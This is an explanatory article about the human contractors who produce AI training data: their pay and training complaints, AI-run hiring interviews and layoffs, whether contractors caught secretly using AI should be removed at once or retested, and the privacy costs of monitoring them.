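Other workers make similar complaints. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on research by a union and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. More than half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of respondents said they were regularly given tasks without adequate training. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting. The survey was small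 and its sponsors campaign for better conditions, so the percentages may not describe the whole workforce.

Recruitment can also select for skills other than judgment. According to Bianet, candidates at several companies face a video interview with an AI avatar that assesses their answers, counts filler words and measures speaking speed. Applicants on Reddit trade advice on passing and say they see no pattern in who gets hired. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Such a low rate doesn't show that the people chosen judge answers more accurately, only that many people applied. If an unpaid interview takes half an hour, applicants spend a combined 25 to 50 hours for each person accepted, which costs the company little.

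People who expect to lose the work anyway have less reason to protect their reputation. In 2025, more than 200 contractors who improved Google's AI lost their jobs, without prior notice according to Deccan Herald, citing *Wired*. A worker in a Bianet article said his team of 30 learned by email that a two-year project for Yandex had ended. Such insecurity plausibly encourages shortcuts, but neither article includes a measure of answer quality.

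### Immediate removal or a second chance

Mercor's policy of immediate removal has a reasonable basis. An honest teacher with a low score still provides some human information, while secret AI use makes all of a teacher's earlier answers suspect. A teacher who gets a warning also learns that reviewers have noticed something, and the next attempt may be harder to detect. Asking people not to use AI is not enough, since about 16% of participants in the Prolific experiment still used it despite a direct request and obstacles to copying.

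A second chance would help contractors who are wrongly accused of using AI. Suppose 10% of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers correctly identify 70% of them but also wrongly suspect 2% of the rest. The developer then removes 700 people who used AI and 180 who did not, so about one removal in five is a mistake. Contractors can't easily appeal if they never learn the reasons for their removal. The developer could keep the signs it looks for secret and offer a paid, supervised session instead. An hour at 50 dollars for all 880 would cost 44,000 dollars, or about 240 dollars for each contractor wrongly suspected. The session would show whether someone can do the work unaided, although it could not prove that their earlier answers were their own.

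Closer supervision can also intrude on workers' privacy. Typing patterns were the best test in the study of survey platforms, but recording them means monitoring people as they work. Bianet reports that Mercor faced class-action lawsuits in April 2026 after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Scale AI, another supplier of training data, agreed that month to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included invasive screen monitoring.

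Paid tests and regular feedback would deal with some of the causes. Teachers have less need to guess if they can ask what a criterion means, and less reason to rush if they are paid for practice. OpenAI's summarisation project gave labellers regular feedback but made other changes at the same time, so its results cannot show how much the feedback helped. Strict rules can also have side effects. In the Prolific study, a direct request not to use AI reduced the share of key terms in the summaries that people still wrote themselves.

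There is very little evidence on whether immediate removal or paid tests with feedback and appeal produces a better model. The workers' accounts and company statements contain no measurements of model quality, and the crowd-work experiments evaluated only the summaries. A developer could assign teachers at random to one approach or the other, train a reward model on each group's answers, and compare the two models on questions that experts had settled separately. A project with ten thousand contractors would have enough teachers for this.
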